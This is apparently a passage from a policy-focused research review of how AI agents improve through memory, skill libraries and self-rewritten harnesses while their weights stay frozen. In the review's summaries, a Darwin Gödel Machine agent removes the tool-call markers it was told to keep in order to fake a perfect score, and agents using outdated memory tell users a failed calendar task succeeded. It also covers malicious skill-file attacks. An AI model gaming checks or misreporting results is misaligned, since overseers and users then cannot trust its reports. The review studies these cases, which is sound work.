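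These results depended on labels identifying each task's family. When a trained program chose the skill instead, the average fell to 0.810. In a separate test, using skills from the wrong family was worse than having no learned skills. The agent scored 0.862 with the right skills, 0.764 with only its initial instruction and 0.686 with the wrong skills.

A lawmaker who wanted to exempt agent memory might require a gate as one condition. The experiment suggests that the law would also have to limit where the agent may use what it has learned. A gate for the refund note would test it on refunds, but the note might cause harm when the agent handles an exchange.

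The agent in this study gathered skills without improving its ability to learn, so its learning wasn't recursive in the sense used in the Nobel laureates' declaration. Cheng and colleagues ignored any proposal to change the editor's own instructions, and the gate never accepted a replacement for a skill that a family already had.

### How much current agents gain

*Memento-Skills* reports some of the largest gains. Its agent uses a frozen model, Gemini-3.1-Flash, and starts with five basic skills, such as web search. The developers tested it on GAIA, a set of practical questions that require browsing and other tools, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions written by experts. The agent practised on one part of each set and then answered questions from the other.

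| Test | Practice questions | Test questions | Without skill revision | With skill revision | Skills at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 100 | 65 | 52.3% | 66.0% | 41 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 788 | 342 | 17.9% | 38.7% | 235 |

Both versions of the system retrieve skills and collect feedback, but the weaker one can't rewrite skills or create new ones in response to failures. The gains of 13.7 and 20.8 percentage points over the weaker version therefore measure the value of revising skills rather than of having a memory at all.

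On GAIA, the gain amounts to about nine more correct answers. The agent never used most of its improved skills in the test, because no test question was similar enough to those it had practiced on. A few widely useful skills may explain the gain, and with 65 questions, part of it could be chance. On Humanity's Last Exam, the agent had more opportunity to reuse its skills, because a skill refined on one biology question often applied to another. During practice, the system compared its answers with the correct ones, which an agent in ordinary use rarely has.

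*Memento-Skills* describes its learning as free of changes to the model's weights. That is true of Gemini, but the developers also trained a much smaller neural network, with about 0.6 billion weights, to choose which skill to use. This training run was far below the level at which monitoring would start in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues. The training contributed little to the results. In a separate test, the agent completed 80 per cent of tasks with the trained network and 79 per cent with an untrained version.

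Chalef and colleagues tested whether one model's experience can help another. A strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, attempted tasks such as serving simulated bank customers, and the researchers' service turned the model's confirmed successes into skills. Three weaker models then attempted the same tasks with and without those skills. The skills raised their pass rates by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points, and most of the gains came on tasks the strong model had solved.

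These are a vendor's results for its own product, and repeating a task that another model has already solved is easier than handling a new one. Still, they are a small but real example of how a copied skill folder could move a released model towards the threshold in Sanders and Casar's proposed bill.

### When memory makes a strong model worse

Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, gave five Claude models the same kind of memory and had them fix 99 bugs in real software projects. For each bug, their system searched records of 300 earlier repairs and supplied a summary of the one that seemed most relevant. The summary described how an agent had located the fault, understood it, fixed it and checked the fix. The last column of the table shows the results when the models instead received a summary of the repair that the benchmark lists as related.

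| Model | No memory | Retrieved summary | Summary of the listed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 24.2% | 23.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 23.2% | 27.3% | 26.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 31.3% | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 47.5% | 39.4% | 42.4% |
| Sonnet 5 | 52.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% |

The three weaker models fixed slightly more bugs with a summary, but the two stronger ones fixed fewer, with Opus 4.8 dropping from 47 to 39. A bad search can't fully explain the drop, because the stronger models also did worse with the listed repair. Chen and colleagues think the summary displaces the reasoning of a model that would have found the fault without help.

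The table reports one run per model, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single number. Chen and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 three times, and without memory it fixed 23, 26 and 25 bugs. The loss for Opus 4.8 is larger than that variation, but most of the other differences are not. Even the full version of their system, which also shows details of the earlier repair to a model that gets stuck, raised Sonnet 4.5's average only from 24.9 to 27.6 per cent, and that difference is not statistically significant. The 17 per cent cost saving was clearer.

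Cheng and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated their experiment with GPT-OSS-120B. The model scored 0.909 without learning anything, and memory raised this only to 0.914, which could be chance. A model that already does well has less to gain from notes. But both studies tested tasks that such models could often do unaided, so the results don't show that memory is harmless in the most capable systems. Notes may help more on tasks that depend on facts no model could know in advance, such as the shop's rule about approval codes.

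### When experience goes out of date

Stored experience can also do harm because the world has changed. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a simple calendar, task list and mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. The calendar's field for participants, for example, was called "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. An agent completed a task on one version and then received a similar task, sometimes on the other version. Nobody told it about the change, and the service accepted requests in the old form without an error message.

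An agent that had used the old calendar typically still wrote "attendees", even when the tool description in its context listed "guests". The calendar then saved the event with no participants, and the agent told the user that everything was in order.

In one set of tests, the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, so an agent could not look up whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. Agents without experience succeeded 63 per cent of the time, those with up-to-date experience always succeeded, and those with outdated experience succeeded 23 per cent of the time. When the documentation was complete, agents without experience succeeded 88 to 100 per cent of the time because they usually looked up what they needed. Agents with experience rarely checked the documentation, and after a change they succeeded only 26 to 49 per cent of the time.

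Xu and colleagues then stored the experience in four ways, using tasks that the agent could hardly ever complete without it.

| Where the experience was | Success if up to date | Success if outdated | First attempt used the old form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the conversation | 100% | 47% | 83% |
| A memory file | 99% | 72% | 37% |
| Retrieved notes | 96% | 76% | 27% |
| A script with a note | 91% | 61% | 71% |

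Outdated experience did harm in every form, and the harm grew with the amount of it. The success rate fell from 46 per cent after one earlier task to 26 per cent after ten.

The obvious remedies mostly failed. Announcing that the service had changed raised success from 46 to 50 per cent. An instruction to read the documentation raised it to 99 per cent when placed next to the user's request, but lowered it to 29 per cent when placed in the agent's general instructions. The instruction also worked only when the documentation contained the answer. The most reliable method was to have the agent read back what the service had stored and correct any errors. This brought success to 91 per cent with complete documentation and 69 per cent without it, but more than doubled the number of calls to the model.

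The services were small and artificial, and real ones often reject requests they can't process. But the experiment shows a gap in admission gates, because each stored method was correct when the agent saved it and would rightly have passed. The refund script would fail in the same way if the shop lowered its limit to $300 and the payment system began holding large refunds without reporting an error.

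### Is writing code closer to self-modification?

A ban could reasonably treat scripts more strictly than notes. An agent consists of a model and the code around it, so saving a new script adds to the agent's own code, whereas a note is only text for the model to read. Sumers and colleagues make the same distinction by grouping an agent's code with its weights. A script also runs without the model considering each step. Scripts can call other scripts, which is how Voyager's library became more powerful as it grew.

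The main objection is that a written instruction can have the same effect as code. A language model acts on text, so a sentence that tells it to request a code leads to the same call as a line of program code would. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, an instruction of 360 characters raised scores on one kind of task by 40 points out of 100 and lowered them on another by 46. Chalef and colleagues warn that agents follow a retrieved skill as instructions, often with access to tools that can move money. They cite research in which attacks using malicious text in skill files succeeded up to 80 per cent of the time against leading models.

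Chalef and colleagues report that written skills improved a small model's performance on simulated household tasks at least about as much as repeated fine-tuning had in earlier work. The two results come from different studies, so the comparison is rough.

The results of Xu and colleagues allow a more direct test of whether code is a deeper change than text. Agents that had only the text of an earlier conversation repeated an outdated method most often, at 83 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for agents with a saved script and 37 per cent for agents with a memory file. If code were the deeper change, the agents with a script should have been the most likely to repeat the method. How closely the stored text resembled the new task may matter more than whether it was executable, although the scripts in this test came with notes, so the two effects are hard to separate.

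A rule that allowed notes and banned scripts would also be easy to evade. An agent with command-line access could save a program as an example in a text file, then copy it out and run it. It could also save a precise description and rewrite the program each time. Skill folders already mix notes and scripts, so an inspector would have to read every SKILL.md file to determine whether the rule allowed it.

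The rule might also make the procedures that agents save harder to check. Code is easier to test than prose because it does the same thing each time, and an engineer can check it without involving a model. Agents that could save only notes would store the same procedures as prose, and the effect of those notes might change whenever the developer replaced the model.

A more useful distinction is whether the model can decline to use what the agent has saved. The model can ignore a note or choose not to call a script, but it has no such choice about code in the harness, which runs on every request and may control what the model sees. Voyager never changed its own harness, but some later agents do.

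## Agents that rewrite their own code while the model stays fixed

A harness is a program, so developers can have a coding agent modify its own harness. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a system that does this over many generations of agents. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for realistic software, so Zhang and colleagues test each change on programming tasks instead. As in evolution, the system keeps many variants and builds on more than just the best one.

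### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The first agent had a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two tools. One tool ran commands, and the other could display or overwrite whole files but not parts of them. Each round of the search has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from its archive, which at the start holds only the first agent.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
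3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. On the harder of two benchmarks, the best agents go on to another 140.
5. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

This is a much looser admission gate than those that protect skill libraries. A weak agent stays in the archive, but the system is less likely to choose it as a parent. The chance of being chosen is proportional to

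w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that solves half its tasks starts with a weight of 0.5. After nine working children its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20 per cent. The search therefore keeps returning to agents it has neglected. This paid off, because the ancestors of the best agent include two that scored lower than their own parents.

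After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents made ordinary engineering changes to their code. They enabled the file tool to show selected lines and replace a single passage, and they had the harness make several attempts at a task and use a model to pick the best. A human-built open-source agent using the same version of Claude solved 51 per cent of the same SWE-bench tasks, so the search roughly matched human engineers.

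Zhang and colleagues also ran weaker versions of the system. The Polyglot scores in this table come from the smaller set of tasks that guided the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent does all the rewriting | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

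The most important run for a ban on self-improvement is the control, in which the first agent did all the rewriting. No improved agent worked on its successors, yet the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Only the other 11 points of the full system's gain can come from agents getting better at changing themselves. Even those are uncertain, because the full run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the control cost about $10,000. Some separate evidence suggests that the improved agents were better at rewriting, since 51 per cent of new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 33 per cent in the control.

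Selecting agents by score can also reward an agent that defeats the scoring method without solving the problem. In a side experiment, the system had to stop the model from inventing the results of tool calls it had not made. The harness inserted markers whenever it ran a tool, and the scoring program treated those markers in the model's text as a sign of invention. One agent reached a perfect score after two rewrites by removing the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they saw more of this behaviour when the code was visible.

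### Rewriting the procedure that makes the changes

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change several parts of the system that people had written, including the diagnosis in step 2 and the rule for choosing parents. The method works for programming because an agent that gets better at fixing other people's code should also get better at fixing its own. Learning to write better poetry would not make an agent better at rewriting itself.

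Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed the fixed diagnosis. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including the meta agent's own code. At first the meta agent receives little more than the locations of the code and past results, and an instruction to change any of the code.

On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had. Two tests outside programming were more informative. In one, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and in the other they wrote reward functions, the scoring rules that a simulated robot uses to learn to move. The table shows median scores from five runs on tasks that the search had not used.

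| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The first agent's zero scores exaggerate the gains on paper decisions. Its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement was learning how to submit an answer. Hyperagents at least matched the system that people had adapted by hand to each task, though their lead over it is not statistically significant.

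Zhang and colleagues tested whether the meta agents had become better at improving agents in general by moving them to a new subject, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent and gave it 50 rounds to build a better grader. The original meta agent typically achieved no gain, while those evolved on paper decisions and robot rewards achieved large gains. Nearly all of the benefit came from the transferred meta agent rather than the transferred task agent. The first grader scored zero because of its format, so one transferable lesson may simply have been to check the format first.

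The hyperagents' additions to their own code included two forms of memory that nobody had given them, a persistent store and a record of how earlier versions had performed. Lawmakers who exempted memory but restricted changes to the harness would have to decide how to treat a memory store that an agent had programmed for itself.

These systems come closer to recursive improvement than any skill library, because a change to the meta agent can affect every later change. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the process speeds itself up or continues without limit. In the main experiments, the models, the tests and the selection of parents all stayed fixed.

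### The AIDE experiments

AIDE, a research agent from Weco AI, takes a program and a score and tries to raise the score by writing candidate solutions. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied the same method to AIDE's own code. An outer agent proposed a rewrite of AIDE, and the rewritten version then worked on a set of AI research tasks, each with a fixed budget. Its grade was its average result on data it could not see. The outer loop kept a rewrite only if this grade beat the best so far.

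Over eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The company's production agent, which engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. The hidden data mattered because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the best agent on the visible scores.

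The first version of the agent always refined its highest-scoring solution and copied the full history of its attempts into most prompts. The final version divided its attempts among five styles, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", favouring styles that had worked well or that it had seldom tried. Every fifth step, it also took the best solution so far and continued it in a different style. It replaced the full history with a short summary, which made prompts 7 to 50 times smaller by the end of a task. If at least 15 per cent of the agent's attempts crashed, the harness put up to three recurring error messages in the prompt as a simple memory of failures.

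One accepted change, a rule meant to discount lucky scores, never affected which solution the agent chose. Another repaired a scoring script that failed completely whenever a single test case failed. An agent under pressure to score well could have exploited that fault.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection.

| Benchmark | First agent | Final agent | Human-engineered agent |
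|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimization contests) | 1536 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent improved on the first everywhere. Its lead over the human-engineered agent is large on the contests but too small to mean much on the research code. The weather result is striking because the selection tasks included nothing similar, but it comes from a single task and three runs. The final agent also cheated less on a separate set of tasks, which involved speeding up pieces of code that a larger program would use. In 55 per cent of cases, the first agent's code looked faster in isolation but crashed or lost more than half of the speedup inside the larger program, compared with 32 per cent for the final agent.

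The word "self-improvement" fits the main run only loosely, because the improved agent never worked on itself. The human-engineered agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, wrote all of the rewrites, while the agent it was improving ran Gemini 3 Flash. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that put an agent from the middle of the run in charge of the rewriting and compared it with the human-engineered one. After three runs each, the average grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent did about as well as the human-engineered one, but three runs are too few to show whether it was better.

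### Where the gains stop

A rewritten harness could matter less as models improve, and the AIDE results on this are mixed. Srikanth and colleagues tested the first and final harnesses with stronger models and a larger budget. On ALE-Bench, every model did better with the final harness. Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with it, while Anthropic's much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with the first one. On MLE-Bench the gains were smaller, and for Fable 5, the strongest model there, the difference was within the margin of error. Part of the advantage on ALE-Bench came from fixing a simple fault in the first harness, which ended 48 runs early because the history outgrew the model's context.

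The Darwin Gödel Machine's results are just as mixed. Its evolved SWE-bench harness raised the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent, a bigger gain than with the original model. Its Polyglot harness, which the system had tested with OpenAI's o3-mini, added only about one point when Claude models used it. Model strength alone can't explain this pattern. A harness may help most when it makes up for a weakness that the model has on the particular task.

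In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026), one frozen DeepSeek model plays text-based games, rewrites the harness it plays with, and rewrites its strategy for revising that harness. The code that runs this top level stays fixed. Progress rose by 39 percentage points in BabyAI, 33 in Crafter, 25 in TextWorld and 15 in MiniHack, but did not improve meaningfully in NLE, a version of the difficult dungeon game NetHack. Zhou proposes two limits on this kind of self-improvement. Selection can't work if the scores don't distinguish better versions from worse ones, and no harness can make up for abilities that the model lacks.

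Zhou attributes the failure in NetHack to both limits. The model was too weak for the game, and because it made almost no progress, it produced almost no useful scores. The experiment therefore can't show which limit came first. A better scoring method, such as one that gives points for partial progress, might have allowed some improvement with the same model.

Zhou switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning while it played, so that extra reasoning could not inflate the results, and switched it on while it rewrote the harness. The harness can therefore contain conclusions that the model would otherwise have reached during the game, so the gains might be smaller for a model that could reason while playing.

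### Do the tests measure improvement?

Zhou also reviews work that questions such results. According to Zhou, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution* (2026) found that automatically rewriting a harness may do no better than giving the original agent more computing time on each task. It also found that evolved harnesses can be badly overfitted, meaning that they work well on the tasks used to evolve them but worse on others.

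The Darwin Gödel Machine is open to both objections. Its best agents made several attempts at each task and cost more to run than the first agent, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the first agent on the same budget. The results also show signs of overfitting. The score rose by 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but by only 16.5 on the full benchmark. The diagnosing model was also given the private tests for the SWE-bench tasks. Zhang and colleagues checked the agents' code by hand and found no answers copied into it, and their SWE-bench agent roughly doubled the Polyglot score even though the search that produced it used no Polyglot tasks. The improvement seems real but smaller than the headline figures.

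Less of the criticism applies to the AIDE experiments, because every agent had the same limits on each task and the benchmarks were new. Their results don't account for the eight days of searching, which is worthwhile only if people then use the agent a lot.

Another paper in Zhou's review, *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, distinguishes the ability to write a good change from the ability to benefit from it. In the AIDE run, Opus 4.7 wrote the changes and Gemini 3 Flash benefited from them. Under a ban on AIs improving other AIs, such as ControlAI's, the fact that these were different models might matter more than whether anyone had retrained a model.

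### The ceiling argument

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) accepts that an agent with fixed weights must eventually stop improving, but denies that fixed weights are evidence of steady behaviour before then.

They measure the quality of an agent's work by a score V between 0 and 1. Call the starting quality V₀ and the gain in round t η_t. If quality can never exceed some ceiling B, all the gains together can't exceed the distance to it:

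η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

An endless series of positive gains with a finite total must shrink towards zero, so a fixed ceiling implies diminishing returns in the end.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues then describe a system as a pair (W, C), where W is the frozen weights and C is the harness, which can change. They make two assumptions, which they label M1 and M2:

- **M1:** rewriting C can enlarge the set of results the system can reach while W stays the same.
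- **M2:** no harness that the model can construct takes quality above a limit V*(W).

M2 implies that the system levels off at or below V*(W), and that only new weights or a new architecture could take it higher. Because of M1, one can infer little from frozen weights about how the system improves before then. Suppose an agent starts at a quality of 0.2 and V*(W) is 0.9. Its gains could double every round for six rounds, from 0.01 to 0.32, bringing its quality to 0.83. An inspector who confirmed each round that the weights were unchanged would still see improvement speed up until the agent was close to the limit.

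They conclude that auditors should track changes to the harness as well as to the model. AI companies do test models with good harnesses under their safety frameworks, but Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues note that new assessments mostly follow training events, so an agent could rewrite its own tools between assessments without triggering a new one.

### Testing the two assumptions

M2 is almost trivially true mathematically, because a score that can't exceed 1 always has some ceiling. The assumption is informative only if V*(W) is well below 1 and really depends on the weights, and there are several reasons to doubt this.

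A harness can contain any program, so it could call a stronger model, or train a new one and send it the difficult work, without changing the original weights. Zhang and colleagues already imagine later versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine that rewrite their own training scripts. M2 would be meaningful only if it excluded such harnesses, so a regulator would need a rule for what a harness may contain.

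Experience also adds information that the weights lack, such as the shop's rule about approval codes, so the best quality an agent can reach depends on what it has encountered as well as on W. Finally, M2 covers only harnesses that the model can build itself. Gemini 3 Flash received a harness written by Opus 4.7, and AutoGPT received Voyager's library, so the limit for a model working alone need not apply to either.

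M1 is true in a weak sense. A refund agent with no way to request an approval code will fail on an $800 refund however often it tries, and a script that requests one makes the refund possible. It is less clear whether agents that rewrite their own harness reach new results or just reach old ones more often. In the weather task, the evolved agents found the same kind of solution in every run, while the first agent and the human-engineered agent found it in at most one run out of three. If the first agent did find it once, the rewriting made the agent more reliable but didn't extend what it could do.

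Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment to distinguish these cases, but they have not run it. It would hold the model fixed and compare four harnesses: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. For each harness, researchers would measure the share of tasks solved in at least one of many attempts. If this share leveled off at the same value for every harness as attempts increased, rewriting would only be making success more frequent. If it leveled off at a higher value for the better harnesses, M1 would hold.

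The reported data can't settle the matter, because the harness stayed the same within each run. Two Claude models revised their solutions to 55 software tasks over four rounds. The average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.029 for the stronger model and from 0.097 to 0.033 for the weaker one. However, scores on solved tasks could not rise further, so later gains had to come from increasingly hard tasks. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of changed code also tended to fall from one saved version to the next, but it fell in a similar way in 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools existed. Revision may therefore taper off for reasons unrelated to a model's ceiling.

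Choosing the best answer from several agents provably can't exceed the ceiling of the best agent among them, though running many copies reaches that ceiling sooner. Voting can beat the best single agent only when the agents' failures are spread over different tasks. A test with 30 agents built on models from one family did not meet this condition, because more than half of them failed on 23 of the 55 tasks.

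### Self-improvement or a bounded search

These systems could be described as self-improving without training. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents changed their own code, nobody approved the individual changes, and the resulting agents solved more than twice as many problems as the original. In Hyperagents, the agents also improved the procedure that produces the changes, and the improvement carried over to a new subject. If a company's engineers had made the same improvements by hand, customers would call it a better product even though the model was the same. A ban that applied only to training would not cover any of these changes.

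The other way to describe this process is as a search for what the model could already do. People chose the model, the tests and most of the selection rules, and the search then tried dozens of harnesses and kept the ones that scored well. Most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain on SWE-bench appeared even when the first agent did all the rewriting. The result was about as good as a harness people had built around the same model. In NetHack, where the model was too weak, Zhou's search found nothing. Zhang and colleagues say that the model limits their system.

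The evidence so far fits the bounded search better, mainly because nobody has shown that improved agents make later improvements come faster. But this is a weaker argument for an exemption than it looks, because training is also a bounded search, for good weights within a fixed architecture, and it has produced very capable systems. A bound is reassuring only if someone knows roughly where it is. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues can't measure the set of results that a system can reach, and their proposed substitute gives only a lower estimate. The ALE-Bench result suggests that the limit can be far above what a simple harness reveals, because Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model, beat a much stronger one when given a better harness. A regulator who tested the model only with the first harness would have underestimated it.

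How high the ceiling is also depends on how much a frozen model's behaviour can change through its context alone.

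## The proof that context can act like a change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proved that, for any single request, a change of weights could have exactly the same effect on a model's output as a piece of context. It also gave a short formula for the change. The result suggests an argument for extending self-modification bans to saved notes, since perhaps the law should treat a note and an edit to the weights alike if they produce the same output.

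### How the update works

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks with two main parts each. The first part, called attention, draws on the whole context and produces a list of numbers for the word the model is processing. The second, a small feedforward network, receives only that list and first multiplies it by a matrix of weights, W. The context can therefore influence this network only by changing the list.

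Suppose a customer asks the shop's support agent for an $800 refund. Call the list a when the note about approval codes is missing from the context, and a + d when the note is there, so that d is the shift the note causes. With the note, the network computes W(a + d). To get the same result without the note, an engineer would need a matrix U such that

(W + U)a = W(a + d)

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves Ua = Wd. Many matrices satisfy this equation. Dherin and colleagues choose the one that changes the weights least, measured by the sum of its squared entries:

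U = (Wd)aᵀ / |a|²

Here aᵀ is the list a written as a row, and |a|² is the sum of its squared numbers. An example with lists of two numbers shows that the formula works. Let

W = [[1, 2], [0, 1]], a = (1, 0), d = (0, 1)

where [1, 2] is the first row of W and [0, 1] the second. To multiply a matrix by a list, multiply each row by the list, number by number, and add up the products. Without the note, the result is Wa = (1, 0).

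With the note, the list becomes a + d = (1, 1). The first row gives 1 + 2 = 3 and the second gives 0 + 1 = 1, so the result is (3, 1).

To find the update, first compute Wd = (2, 1) and |a|² = 1. Multiplying the column (2, 1) by the row (1, 0) gives

U = [[2, 0], [1, 0]], so W + U = [[3, 2], [1, 1]]

Multiplying this new matrix by a alone also gives (3, 1). The rest of the network receives the same numbers in both cases, so it produces the same output.

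In real blocks, a bypass adds the attention output to the block's final result, so the shift d also reaches that result without passing through W. The full theorem therefore includes a second correction, a list of numbers added at the end of the block.

U has the form of the smallest possible LoRA adapter, with r = 1. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, such an adapter consists of 8,192 numbers. But nobody trains this adapter, the model never computes it, and the weight file stays the same. Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit, meaning that the model's ordinary calculation gives the same answer as a calculation with updated weights would.

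The researchers checked the formula on a ten-layer transformer they had trained to solve regression problems. Its outputs with the context differed from its outputs with the changed weights by about a millionth, which is typical of computer rounding error.

The theorem converts any shift a context causes into a change of weights, but it places no limit on the possible shifts, so it doesn't establish how far a frozen model can improve through its context.

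### Llama, Gemma and other current models

The first proof relied on a list of adjustable numbers at the end of each block, which many recent models don't have. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) extended the result to these models. Changing a set of scaling factors absorbs the bypass in Google's Gemma, and changing the last weight matrix of the feedforward network does so in Llama and Falcon. The proof also covers Mixtral, which uses only some of its feedforward networks for each word.

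The updates for a whole model have to be worked out one block at a time. Once the first block gives the right output without the context, the second block receives the right input, so the same method applies to it, and so on through the remaining blocks.

Goldwaser and colleagues tested this on a version of Gemma 3 with about a billion weights. They prompted it to write a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot. For each new token, they removed all the earlier text, computed weight updates to replace it, and compared the result with the original model's output. With 32-bit numbers, the two models chose the same token every time. With the less precise 16-bit numbers common in practice, they agreed 87.5 per cent of the time, and a more stable version of the formula raised this to 100 per cent. The method also worked when part of the context was an image.

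### Why a single update is not enough

The formula contains a and d, which both depend on the request, so a different request needs a different update. The worked example shows why one matrix can't replace all these updates.

Let a second refund request have the list (0, 1). Multiplying the first update by this list gives (0, 0), so the update has no effect on the second request at all. Now suppose the note shifts the second list by (1, 0). An update for that request alone would have to add W(1, 0) = (1, 0) to the result. One matrix can handle both requests:

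M = [[2, 1], [1, 0]]

M adds (2, 1) to the result for the first request and (1, 0) for the second, as required. But suppose a third request, for a refund of only $80, has the list (1, 1), which is the sum of the first two lists, and the note rightly makes no difference to it. M still adds (3, 1), because a matrix's effect on the sum of two lists is always the sum of its effects on each. Attention isn't restricted in this way, so a note can affect the first two requests without affecting the third.

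In a real model the lists contain thousands of numbers, and one matrix could match a few thousand sufficiently different requests exactly, but an agent handles many more. The updates also differ within a single response, because each position in the text has its own, as Innocenti and Achour (2025) show in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*. Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute theirs for every token of the Mars forecast, and they conclude that their formula doesn't yield one change of weights that absorbs the context for every query.

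Dherin and colleagues approximate the updates for different requests with one fixed matrix, which they call a thought patch. They compute the updates for a sample of requests and find the matrix that fits them best. In a small regression model, a patch computed from up to 100 sample requests also worked fairly well on new ones. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) developed the method for Gemma 3 and compared the patched model with the original model, which had the instructions or facts in its context.

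| Task | Original model with context | Patched model without context |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translating French words | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Invented dictionary, 4 entries | 100% | 100% |
| Invented dictionary, 32 entries | 100% | 91% |

The patch captured a simple instruction perfectly from ten examples, but it lost some facts as the dictionary grew. Accuracy on the dictionary also fell sharply when questions followed a different template from those used to compute the patch. The patched model had learned the entries partly as answers to questions in a particular form, whereas a model with the dictionary in its context can look up an entry however someone asks for it.

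### Whether in-context learning is gradient descent

Three years before the theorem, *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) made the stronger claim that transformers do something similar to gradient descent while they read examples in their context. Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. It adjusts all the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error. If this claim were true of language models, an agent reading its notes would be carrying out a form of the procedure that several proposals regulate as training.

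The evidence came from attention-only transformers trained on simple regression tasks, in which the network had to infer a rule from example points. The trained transformers either behaved much like a model trained by gradient descent on the same points or had weights that matched a hand-built design for performing gradient descent.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that this shows what a transformer can do when trained for the purpose, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. They add that the hand-built design needs some matrices whose entries are more than 99.99 per cent zeros, while the matrices in LLaMA, a real language model, are far less sparse.

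Their other main argument is that the order of examples affects in-context learning more than it affects gradient descent. Gradient descent averages the error over a batch of examples, so shuffling the batch makes no difference, while language models are sensitive to the order of examples in their context. Training methods that process a few examples at a time do depend on order, but Shen and colleagues found that they were still much less sensitive to it than in-context learning.

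Shen and colleagues then gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples of a task, either in its context or as fine-tuning data, and compared the model's ten most likely next tokens. These differed more between the two methods than they did when the examples in the context were reordered. Fine-tuning on so few examples also worked badly: on a task of sorting news stories by topic, accuracy was 42 per cent after fine-tuning on eight examples and 69 per cent after 512. Shen and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the idea in every form. Gradient descent might take place in some small part of the model, and they could test only a few of the possible parts.

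Dherin and colleagues also describe their updates as gradient descent. The implicit update changes a little with each token the model reads, and they write each change as a step that reduces an error. But they acknowledge that this form is a matter of algebra, because any sequence of changes can be written as W − h∇L if the error function L can be chosen afterwards.

They offer better evidence from regression. In a simplified transformer with specially chosen weights, the implicit update equals one step of ordinary gradient descent. In a trained one, the implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as the updates from fine-tuning on the same examples. Shen and colleagues consider both kinds of model unrepresentative, so the dispute about language models remains open. Goldwaser and colleagues, who did test language models, say the equivalence doesn't show that a transformer runs such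 a learning algorithm.

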